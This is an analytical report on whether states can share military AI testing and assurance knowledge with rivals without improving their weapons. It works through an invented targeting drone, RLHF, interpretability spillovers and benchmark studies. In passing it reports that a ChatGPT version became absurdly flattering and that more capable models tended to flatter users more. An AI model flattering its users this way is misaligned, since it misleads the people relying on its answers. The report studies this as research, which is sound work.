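# Whether military AI assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge

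## The question and the terms it needs

Armed forces are building artificial intelligence into drones, surveillance systems and staff work, and some can test these systems better than others. Suppose one state has better testing methods than its rival, which is fielding military AI anyway. The first state can keep its methods to itself or share some of them. If one of the rival's drones attacked the wrong vehicles near a disputed border, it could start fighting that harms both states and that neither government wants. If the first state's methods would make such an attack less likely, sharing them would help protect the first state too.

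Testing is also part of how a state gets weapons that work. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, notes that any measure that succeeds in improving other states' testing could leave adversaries with more effective AI systems, and that a government has to judge whether it fears a rival's better weapons or its unsafe ones more. The judgement would be easier if the two kinds of knowledge could be separated, so that a state could share what prevents accidents without also sharing what helps win battles.

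Competition gives both the United States and China reasons to hurry. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that racing China to field systems is risky because some will not work as intended in battle. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy nonetheless treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than AI systems that imperfectly match their makers' intentions. It also describes the Chinese army's efforts to bring language models into its command and intelligence work.

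### An invented drone

In an invented example, the rival fields a drone with a camera and an image model, which is software that marks the objects it recognises in a picture. The model detects 90 of 100 tanks in clear conditions and 50 of 100 in smoke. It also mistakes 6 of 100 civilian trucks for tanks.

An error rate of six in 100 trucks is serious when trucks far outnumber tanks. On a road with 20 tanks and 200 civilian trucks, in clear weather, the model marks 18 of the tanks and 12 of the trucks as tanks. Two in five of the vehicles it marks are therefore trucks, and a drone that fires on every mark will kill many drivers.

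### Assurance, testing and control

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which comes largely from the Pentagon's AI office, defines the product of that work as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The first half of that phrase is about effectiveness. The paper's definition of harm also includes damage to mission outcomes, so a missed tank counts as a harm, as does a burnt truck. An engineer working to these definitions would try to fix both of the drone's faults, and a state that shared everything that engineer knows would improve the rival's aim as well as its restraint.

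It helps to define two kinds of knowledge separately before asking whether they can be separated in practice. Assurance knowledge is what people must know to test a system, justify confidence in it and maintain that confidence. Capability is what the weapon can do, and capability knowledge is what people must know to make it better at finding or hitting targets, making decisions, or surviving.

Test and evaluation is narrower than assurance. It means running a system under chosen conditions and judging the results against requirements. Engineers do some of it in controlled settings during development, and testers repeat it later under conditions close to real use. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a brief from an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends that US agencies set acceptable failure rates in advance and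 compare the results with them before deciding whether to deploy. If the rival had set a ceiling of 2 trucks in 100, its drone would fail. The US National Academies cite the view that testing "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments".

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training, whether by chance or through an opponent's effort. The drone's fall from 90 to 50 is a failure of robustness whether the smoke came from a burning field or from a tank crew's smoke launchers.

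Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Image models usually attach a confidence figure to each detection, such as 80 per cent for a particular tank. If about 80 in 100 of the detections given that figure are tanks, the model is well calibrated; if only 55 are, it is overconfident. Better calibration can show an operator that a detection through smoke is little better than a guess, so that he holds fire, even if the model finds no more tanks than before.

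People who look after nuclear weapons have long distinguished positive control, which is assurance that a weapon works when ordered, from negative control, which is assurance that it does not act otherwise. ("Positive human control", a common phrase in writing on nuclear launch, means instead that a human makes the decision.) The American Patriot air-defence system has failed in both ways, as CNAS recounts. In 1991 an error in a battery's timing software let a Scud missile through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. In the invented case, the 50 tanks that the drone misses in smoke are a weakness of positive control, and the 6 trucks are a weakness of negative control. A neighbour who fears accidents cares mostly about the trucks and may be quite content for the drone to miss tanks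 in smoke.

### What a learned model changes

The Patriot's timing fault was in conventional software, where engineers can trace explicit rules and check whether the program follows them. Some AI systems also run on rules that programmers wrote by hand. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets these systems aside because, from a tester's point of view, they are "just software" and the standard methods apply.

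Machine learning works differently. The drone's developers run a process that compares the model's output on many labelled pictures with the correct labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the error. The rule for recognising a tank comes out of this training, and nobody writes it down. An inspector can't read it from the parameters either, because a vision model may have hundreds of millions of them and in general none has a plain meaning. The rival's ministry can write "detect tanks, ignore trucks" in a contract, but testers have no full written specification of which patterns of pixels count as a tank to check the model against.

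Testers can therefore only sample the possible situations. The Department of Defense lists several difficulties with this: small changes in the input can alter the output, the output depends in complicated ways on the training data, and developers change the system's configuration so fast that earlier results may not apply to the current version. These difficulties weaken any inference from the situations a team tested to those it did not. Kapusta and colleagues add that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

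This matters for sharing because it affects what form assurance knowledge takes. Much of what is needed for a bridge fits in a code of practice, but a large part of what is needed for the drone consists of particular pictures, failures and the conditions that produced them. A picture that exposes a fault can also help remove that fault through training.

### What the rival would have had anyway

In this report, assurance knowledge is separable from capability knowledge if it lets a rival reduce accidents or unwanted attacks without a militarily significant gain over what it would have had anyway. The baseline is what the rival's engineers would have achieved using the open literature and their own work, rather than what its drones can do today.

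Suppose the giver's methods would raise the drone's detection rate in smoke from 50 to 80 tanks in 100. If the rival would have reached 75 unaided in the same time, the gift adds 5 tanks in 100. If the rival would have stayed at 50, the same gift adds 30, because the baseline is lower.

That baseline is already high for general methods. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers testing for datasets, the models trained on them, and whole systems, and it is marked for unlimited public distribution. So is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which followed seven months later. An American delegation that went through either document with a rival's test officers would add rather little to what those officers could download, apart from the unwritten practical know-how of experienced testers.

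A high baseline does not remove the problem, because a transfer can still give a rival knowledge sooner than it would have found it alone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers do eventually. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This is reasonable, but the argument is weaker for slow-moving matters, such as how to run a test organisation, than for a new training technique.

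Separability is thus a matter of degree. A method that reduced the truck errors from 6 to 2 and left both tank figures unchanged would be near the separable end. A method that improved detection in smoke but left the truck errors at 6 would be at the other end, even if its inventors considered it reliability work. Most real methods would presumably change several of the numbers at once. Even reducing the truck errors has a military use, because a drone that wastes fewer missiles on trucks has more left for tanks. Someone could easily go on to claim that reliability work simply is capability work.

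How far assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge also depends on the item. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of civilian AI safety research. They judged common protocols and methods for verifying claims about a system easier to share than infrastructure and joint evaluations. Their assessments rest on reasoning, not measurements, and do not cover weapons. Their reason for favouring protocols still applies to weapons, because a protocol mostly codifies what all parties already know, so its risk grows with how specific it is.

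Whether assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge is a different question from whether to share it. A government that feared a border accident enough might give a rival assurance knowledge even if it expected that knowledge to make the rival's drones more effective too.

### How a transfer can hurt the giver

The most obvious harm is that the rival's weapons perform better. A drone that finds 80 tanks in smoke where it used to find 50 will destroy more of the giver's army if war comes. Material made purely for measurement can have this effect. RAND points out that developers could use a test of how well an AI system conducts cyberattacks to train the system to conduct them.

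A transfer can also weaken the giver's own position without changing the rival's drone. If the giver's engineers warn that image models miss vehicles under a certain kind of netting, they probably learned this from their own drone, and the rival now knows which netting to buy. The same warning can also deprive the giver of a countermeasure. Its tank crews may be relying on nets and smoke to hide them, and they lose that cover once the rival trains its model on pictures of vehicles hidden this way. Such measures, which include camouflage, decoys and corrupted data, are called counter-AI. They work only while the opponent's model has the weakness they exploit.

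Assurance knowledge can also affect how many weapons the rival fields, and how soon. Weapons have to pass testing first, so a state that gets through it faster has its weapons earlier. Kapusta and colleagues present this as an advantage of their framework, which they expect to help developers get new products to users faster. CNAS argues in *Off Target* that, as models grow more capable, trust will replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces can use them for. If the rival's generals were keeping 400 drones in a depot because of those 6 trucks in 100, fixing that problem would put 400 more drones at the front, even if no drone had become any better at finding tanks.

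Finally, the rival may use the same drones more boldly. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead a driver to go faster, and recalls that American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons. With fewer errors to fear, the rival's commanders might send the drone over busier roads or let it fire without an operator's check. If the error rate falls from 6 in 100 to 2 in 100 but the drone meets 400 trucks a week instead of 100, the number of trucks it mistakes for tanks each week rises from 6 to 8. The giver's help would then have led to more of the accidents it was meant to prevent. Using more drones could have the same result even if commanders were no bolder.

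### What a state might hand over

The candidates run from the very general to the very particular:

- Guidance on process, meaning how to organise hazard analysis, testing, incident reporting and documentation. For the drone this might be advice that people outside the design team should test it in bad weather. CNAS suggests that a state could limit itself to this level and withhold technical detail.
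- Methods for improving robustness or calibration, such as a recipe for adding artificial smoke to training pictures.
- An evaluation harness, which is the software that feeds test cases to a model, records its outputs and scores them. Bucknall and colleagues think that general frameworks for evaluation, such as the British AI Safety Institute's Inspect, probably expose no sensitive information.
- Findings about failures, for instance that models of a given type lose a tank once smoke covers its tracks. The giver may have found the fault in its own drone or by examining the rival's.
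- Test plans and assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions, so a real one would describe where and against what the giver means to fly its drone.
- Test data and simulators. A set of several thousand pictures of tanks and trucks in smoke, each with its correct label, would let the rival's engineers measure their drone's faults exactly. They could also train the next version on it.

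## The argument that reliability work is capability work

Anyone who doubts that a state can safely share assurance knowledge has a simple argument available:

1. A weapon's military value is its performance in real, adverse conditions.
2. Robustness is performance in adverse conditions.
3. In machine learning, engineers remove a failure by improving the same model that does the task.
4. Whoever learns to remove failures therefore learns to build a better weapon.

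If this is sound, nobody can make the rival's drone less dangerous to truck drivers without also making it more dangerous to tanks.

### Performance in bad conditions

A weapon's usefulness depends on how it performs in battle. Armies fight in smoke, rain and darkness against opponents who hide, so a drone that works only on clear days is of little use to them. Armed forces therefore test weapons again under field conditions, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for doing this with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Laboratory scores are a poor substitute for these tests. In a report on American military testing, CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

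A weapon's military value depends not only on hitting targets but also on its price, the number available, and whether its users can avoid attacking the wrong targets. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft. But if avoiding such mistakes is part of military value, then knowledge that helps prevent them also provides a military gain, so this broader definition doesn't help a state find something safe to share.

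The second premise looks true almost by definition. If engineers raise the drone's detections in smoke from 50 tanks in 100 to 80, they have made it both more robust and better at fighting. Depending on how robustness is scored, though, the score can rise while performance falls. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, such as changing an airline booking. It scored robustness as the success rate under disturbed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The original drone, which finds 90 tanks in 100 in clear weather and 50 in smoke, would score about 0.56. A worse drone that found only 50 in either condition would score 1. This does little to help the giver separate the two kinds of knowledge, since nobody improves a weapon's robustness by making it worse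 in clear weather.

A better objection is that assurance includes much more than robustness. Negative control often means making a weapon hold fire, abort or wait, which can lower its hit rate. Suppose the rival adds a rule that the drone may not fire into smoke. Before the rule, the drone found 180 of 200 tanks in clear weather and 50 of 100 in smoke. Now it can attack only the 180. The rule prevents attacks on the other 50, but it also prevents every mistaken attack in smoke. Knowing how to write and test such a rule is assurance knowledge, and it does not help the drone recognize targets.

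### One model for the task and its failures

The third premise is specific to machine learning. Nobody wrote the drone's rule for trucks, so engineers can't correct it by editing a line of code. The same parameters produce its 6 mistaken trucks and its 90 detected tanks, so engineers who want fewer mistakes usually collect pictures of the trucks it misidentified, label them correctly and train the model further. If the training goes well, the model gets better at telling trucks from tanks, which both reduces its mistakes and helps it detect tanks.

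Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give this view general support in *Safetywashing*. They describe safety and capability as intertwined in AI, unlike in ordinary computer systems, where improvements in security are easier to distinguish from improvements in speed. They note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that many of the safety tests they examined mostly track general capability.

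Ren and colleagues also point to methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general. Whether such methods offer the separation a cautious state wants depends on what counts as capability. For image models, the researchers use accuracy on a standard set of photographs. By an equivalent measure, training that raised the drone's detections in smoke from 50 to 80 but left its clear-weather figure at 90 would count only as safety progress. Yet a tank crew that hides behind smoke would lose much of its protection. Work that can be separated from general capability may therefore still be inseparable from military capability.

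There is also evidence that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks, repeating each task five times. The newer models succeeded more often, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent across runs as larger ones. If improving a model always removed its failures, reliability should have improved more. However, the study covers civilian agents and shows that capability can rise without much gain in reliability. The argument about weapons is that improving reliability improves capability, so these results weaken it only indirectly.

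### Measuring a fault and repairing it

A more direct answer to the third premise is that much assurance work leaves the model unaltered. When testers fly the drone past 100 trucks and count 6 mistakes, they don't change its parameters. The rival's ministry can respond to the result by grounding the drone, restricting its use or warning its operators, none of which makes the drone better at recognising a tank.

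Measurement makes repair easier, and more detailed measurement helps more. The rival's engineers can learn from an error rate only that they have a problem. If they learn that most of the misidentified trucks carried long pipes on their roofs, which look like gun barrels from above, they know which pictures to collect. If they also had the pictures, correctly labelled, they could start retraining the same day. A team that already trains models well needs little more than a description of a fault to repair it, so in this respect the same report helps a strong rival more than a weak one.

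Some developers want to shorten that path further. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that interpretability tools should let people fix a fault as well as understand it, by changing or removing particular mechanisms in the model. In *Intentional Design*, it also hopes to guide training, whose results it thinks are understood only at the coarsest level. These are a company's hopes for its own product, but to the extent that they come true, the tools used to find the drone's faults will also help fix them.

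### Limits around the model

Engineers can also prevent an accident by restricting what the drone does with the model's output. Three kinds of limit are common in discussions of autonomous weapons:

- A geographic bound stops the drone from firing outside a permitted area. The program compares the drone's position with a stored boundary and blocks the weapon if the drone is on the wrong side.
- An abort rule ends an attack when some condition holds, for instance when the radio link fails or the target passes behind a house.
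- Human confirmation means that an operator looks at each marked vehicle and must approve the attack.

A rule that keeps the drone from firing within five kilometres of the disputed border would prevent the accident the neighbour fears most, even if the model went on mistaking 6 trucks in 100 for tanks. The rule's designers don't need to know why the model makes these mistakes. They can write the rule in conventional software and check it by conventional means. However, the rule also keeps the drone from firing at real tanks within the five kilometres.

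Requiring human confirmation is less clearly a military sacrifice. If the operator rejects 10 of the 12 trucks that the drone marks on the road and, by mistake, 1 of the 18 tanks, the drone attacks 17 tanks and 2 trucks. The weapon discriminates much better without any change to the model, although it attacks more slowly and depends on a radio link. So an external limit can bring a military benefit too, but this one is so familiar that a rival would hardly need to learn it from a foreign government.

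Some limits also depend on the model they constrain. A rule that aborts an attack when the model's confidence falls below 80 per cent works only if the model is well calibrated. If the model is overconfident, the rule lets through many attacks it was meant to stop, so someone has to correct the confidence figures first.

### The trade-off between detections and false alarms

The simplest limit is a score threshold. The drone's model scores each vehicle it detects, and the drone marks the vehicle as a tank if the score exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold removes vehicles with borderline scores from the list, including both trucks and real tanks.

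Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, with the share of trucks mistaken for tanks on the horizontal axis and the share of tanks detected on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, so changing the threshold moves the drone along it. A model that is better at telling tanks from trucks has a higher curve.

Suppose the drone detects 90 of every 100 tanks and mistakes 6 of every 100 trucks for tanks, and a stricter threshold lowers these figures to 80 and 1. This is a move along the curve, because the model is no better at telling the vehicles apart. Suppose instead that the engineers retrain the model, and it detects 95 tanks and mistakes 3 trucks. The curve itself has moved, because no change of threshold could have improved both figures. The table adds two other settings of the retrained model and shows what each would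 mean on the road with 20 tanks and 200 trucks.

| Model and threshold | Tanks detected per 100 | Trucks mistaken per 100 | Tanks marked on the road | Trucks marked on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original threshold | 90 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Original model, stricter threshold | 80 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Retrained model, first threshold | 95 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Retrained model, strict threshold | 90 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
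| Retrained model, loose threshold | 98 | 6 | about 20 | 12 |

If the rival neighbour only wants fewer burnt trucks, the old model with a strict threshold is better than the retrained model at its first setting, with 2 burnt trucks instead of 6. The old model would also meet a ceiling of 2 mistaken trucks in 100, which the retrained model, at 3, would not. The neighbour can find the strict threshold without any secret knowledge by testing different thresholds on a set of labelled pictures.

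A strong reply is that a rival given the better model can choose any point on its curve. It may still detect 90 tanks and cut the mistaken trucks to 1, as the giver hoped. Or it may loosen the threshold until the drone again mistakes 6 trucks but detects 98 tanks instead of 90. The gift has then improved the weapon and left the neighbour's truck drivers as badly off as before. The rival needs to change only one number to do this, and the giver could not easily tell that it had.

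The same rival might well want both settings. On the border road, going from the original threshold to the strict one gives up 2 tanks and spares 10 trucks. In a battle against 100 tanks with 20 trucks nearby, the same change gives up 10 tanks and spares about 1 truck. A government that didn't want an accidental war could sensibly order the strict setting in peacetime and the loose one once war began.

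A strict threshold can make the weapon more useful in battle even though it lowers the detection rate. Suppose the drones on the border road carry 18 missiles in total and every missile destroys what it hits. At the original threshold, two in five marked vehicles are trucks, so if the drones fire at vehicles in the order they are marked, they destroy about 11 tanks, compared with 16 at the strict threshold.

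A simple calibration correction passes every confidence score through the same rising scale, so that 80 per cent might become 55. The vehicles stay in the same order, so the curve doesn't move. The curve moves when discrimination changes, and one can measure discrimination by repeatedly picking a tank and a truck at random and counting how often the tank has the higher score. Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in their agents, comparing successful and failed tasks. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where it had worsened in some of the newest models. This is fairly good evidence that the two can develop separately. A state that taught its rival only how to correct confidence scores would help operators know when the drone's identifications were unreliable,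 without changing how well it told targets apart.

### Human feedback, from safety work to product

The argument has support beyond hypothetical drone examples, because safety research on language models has contributed to capability before. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that people concerned with AI safety developed partly to make models do what their users intend.

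*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, the company's language model. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly.

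The new models were safer in several ways. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the user's text, they made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. They also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the user asked for respectful language, though they were no better on tests of bias. They were also far more useful. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A single change to the model itself made it both safer and more useful, which is roughly what we would expect from the third premise.

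Ouyang and colleagues report that the method also lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original kind of training. So a safety method may at first make a model worse at some tasks, which gives its developers a strong reason to recover the lost performance. RAND adds that the same method can train a model towards freedom and equality or towards the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, depending on what the raters reward.

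Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people began to dispute whether this work had done net harm. Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought simpler training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well commercially. He also thought that safety researchers, who are few and aren't trying to speed things up, contribute only a small part of capability progress. A critic in the discussion credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that the product had advanced AI capability as much as $10 billion of investment would have.

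Christiano and the critic came closer once they had agreed on what they were counting. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring forward the arrival of human-level AI by a week or two. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed progress three to five times as much per dollar as the average AI investment. These are all guesses, since nobody can observe how AI would have developed from 2022 without the method.

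Christiano had argued that others would increasingly have adopted human feedback for their own reasons. The critic replied that in that case the safety researchers had achieved nothing by developing it first. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. The same reasoning applies when a state shares a method with a rival. If the rival was about to discover the method anyway, sharing it does little harm but also prevents few accidents, so a state that discounts the harm for this reason must also discount the benefit.

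### Interpretability and faster models

The second spillover began with research into how language models work internally, rather than how to train them. Researchers had found components, which they named induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The discovery helped explain how Transformers, the standard design for language models, pick up a pattern from the text they are given.

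*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this finding to improve a competing design, the state space model. Transformers compare every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this, but they had been worse at language. Fu and colleagues tested them on two small artificial tasks taken from the work on induction heads. In the first, a model must recall what came after a special marker. One existing state space model did this correctly 35.6 per cent of the time and another 6.8 per cent, while a Transformer's attention mechanism was always right.

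The failures suggested that the models lacked a way to remember what followed a particular event and a way to compare distant parts of a text. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to supply both, and it scored 100 per cent. On ordinary web text, a model built from H3 came close to a Transformer of the same size, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the Transformer. The hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. That speed comes from the state space design rather than from induction heads, but the interpretability work helped make the design good enough to use.

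H3 is a difficult case for anyone who hopes to share ways of measuring a model's flaws while withholding ways of fixing them. The research on induction heads contained no plan for H3, but its explanation and two tests were enough for capable engineers to design it. RAND worries that more efficient designs like H3 are no safer, yet put AI within reach of developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies under American export controls on chips. Such designs would also help small drones, which can carry only small processors.

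Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives further examples and regards them as a credit to the field. One resembles the drone case. In 2013 two researchers developed a new method of tracing what an image model responds to, which helped them find a classifier that outperformed the best existing ones on a standard test of classifying photographs. Potts, who defends interpretability, thinks its best techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. He also says he still has no success story in safety. He notes that when a version of ChatGPT became absurdly flattering, people discovered the problem by watching its behaviour and fixed it by adjusting its training and instructions.

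Some alignment researchers conclude from this record that publishing interpretability work does net harm, because more people work on capability than on safety and they find the insights easier to use. Others answer that its effect on capability has so far been slight, that nobody can make advanced AI safe without understanding it, and that secrecy would badly damage a young field. Both sides may be right about the past. They disagree largely about what interpretability will be able to do once it works well. The case against publishing matters more for a state deciding what to give a rival than for a scientist deciding whether to publish, because the state can choose its recipient and has already identified that recipient as a possible enemy.

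### How far the argument reaches

The conclusion that whoever learns to remove failures learns to build a better weapon holds for methods that change the model itself. A recipe for adding artificial smoke to training images is a clear example, even if it is called safety work. It improves detection, and the rival's engineers can reuse it on the next drone. They can also turn any reduction in mistakes into more hits by adjusting the detection threshold. Correcting the model's confidence scores is a partial exception, because it doesn't change the trade-off between finding tanks and mistaking trucks for them.

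The conclusion is weaker for measurement. A rival that learns how to organise a test or estimate an error rate still has to fix any faults it finds, and the American manual on operational testing is already public. But H3 shows that a well-chosen test can point engineers towards a better design, so the more precisely a measurement identifies a weakness, the less a state should rely on the difference between finding it and fixing it.

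The argument is weakest for limits placed around the model. A rule against firing near the border may persuade a nervous ministry to field drones it would otherwise have kept in store, which is bad for the neighbour. But the rule doesn't improve the drone's vision. If war comes, the ministry can delete the rule and have the same drone as before, whereas a model trained to see through smoke keeps that ability.

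## Do safety measurements track general capability?

If removing failures and building better models were the same work, the models that score best on general ability should also score best on safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, tasks or pictures with a rule for scoring the answers). Their result applies to the models of that time. The strongest chat models in the study, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now well behind the leaders.

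"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" warns that a company could train a bigger model, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise, and advertise the rise as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing.

### Ranking models by capability and by safety

The study covered 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. To measure each model's general capability with a single number, the researchers ran every model on 12 well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale so that an average model got 0 on each. They then combined the 12 scores into a weighted sum called the first principal component, choosing the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This works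 because a model that is good at school mathematics is usually good at medical questions too. For the chat models, the sum captured about 71 per cent of the variation in all 12 scores.

Next they ranked the models by capability and again by safety on a particular benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 per cent, reversed rankings give −100, and unrelated rankings give close to 0. With five models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours lowers the correlation from 100 to 80. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs.

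For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifies unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9 |
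| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4 |
| Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | Classifies photographs that an attacker has altered | −41.8 |
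| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Ranking the chat models by the computing power used to train them gave similar results, such as 83.1 per cent for TruthfulQA. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model.

The two image benchmarks are the closest to the drone example. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, so it resembles the case of smoke from a burning field. The other benchmark uses gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's own parameters to work out which small changes to a picture will mislead it most. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Better image models almost always did better on the ImageNet-A photographs, but they did not do better against the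 attacks.

The contrast is less clear than it looks because the two figures come from different groups of models. The ImageNet-A figure comes from ordinary image models. The attack figure comes from models that developers had already trained to resist attacks, and many of these were the same few designs trained against attacks of different strengths. Such training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so part of the negative correlation may only reflect the strength of the attacks used in training.

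A property that correlates negatively with capability is not independent of it. The biosecurity score's correlation is so strongly negative because the score comes from a knowledge test, reversed so that less knowledge earns a higher score. The sycophancy figure means that more capable models tended to flatter their users more. A rival therefore can't expect larger models to fix sycophancy, but it can expect them to do better on difficult natural images, even without outside help.

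These results were hard to predict. For most areas, Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments both for and against a link between safety measurements and general capability. One can argue that a model must understand the world better to resist attacks, or that resisting them doesn't require greater general capability. Their measurements fit the first argument for ImageNet-A and the second for jailbreaks. A government that relied on argument alone would probably have misjudged one of the two.

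### Two ways to score calibration

For calibration, the answer depends on the formula. A common measure is the Brier score. For each identification, one takes the model's stated confidence, subtracts 1 if the model was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Ren and colleagues use a version that does this for every possible answer to a question, not only the chosen one. The simple version is enough to show the problem. Suppose we group together all identifications with the same stated confidence, *c*, and call the share of them that were right *p*. The score then splits into two parts:

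Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part, the calibration term, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The second part, the refinement term, shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so a model can reduce it by being right more often. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone.

Suppose drone A identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly but always states a confidence of 80 per cent. Drone B identifies only 60 correctly and always states 60 per cent.

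| Drone | Right per 100 | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Root-mean-square calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Only drone B's operator can trust the drone's stated confidence, but drone A has a much better Brier score because it makes fewer mistakes.

The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, the chat models' ranking by Brier score correlated at 95.5 per cent with their ranking by accuracy. For root-mean-square calibration error the figure was 20.1 per cent. Among image models the two figures were 98.5 and 15.2. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the overall capability score.)

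Two other tests weaken the result somewhat. The correlation for root-mean-square calibration error was 38.6 per cent on medical questions and 47.9 per cent on a test of physical common sense, which is above the study's threshold for a low correlation. When the researchers rescaled the models' confidence scores with a single adjustment, the figures fell to 31.0 and −7.0 per cent. Calibration therefore seems fairly separate from accuracy when measured with a formula that leaves accuracy out. A ministry that judged a gift of calibration methods by comparing Brier scores across different drones would mostly be measuring which drone had the better model.

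### Later studies of more models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones, so the overlap that Ren and colleagues found persists in models newer than those they tested.

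An item from a bias benchmark shows how a safety score can measure reasoning. A model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

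Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use a language model to grade answers tended to agree with one another, and that this shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Some of the correlations between safety and capability may therefore come from the design of the tests.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether language models acting as agents are inclined towards dangerous behaviour, reports a weaker link between safety and general capability, with a correlation of only about 10 per cent. It measures capability with a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Ren and colleagues had counted the same leaderboard as a safety benchmark, for alignment with human preferences, so researchers disagree about whether some tests measure safety or capability.

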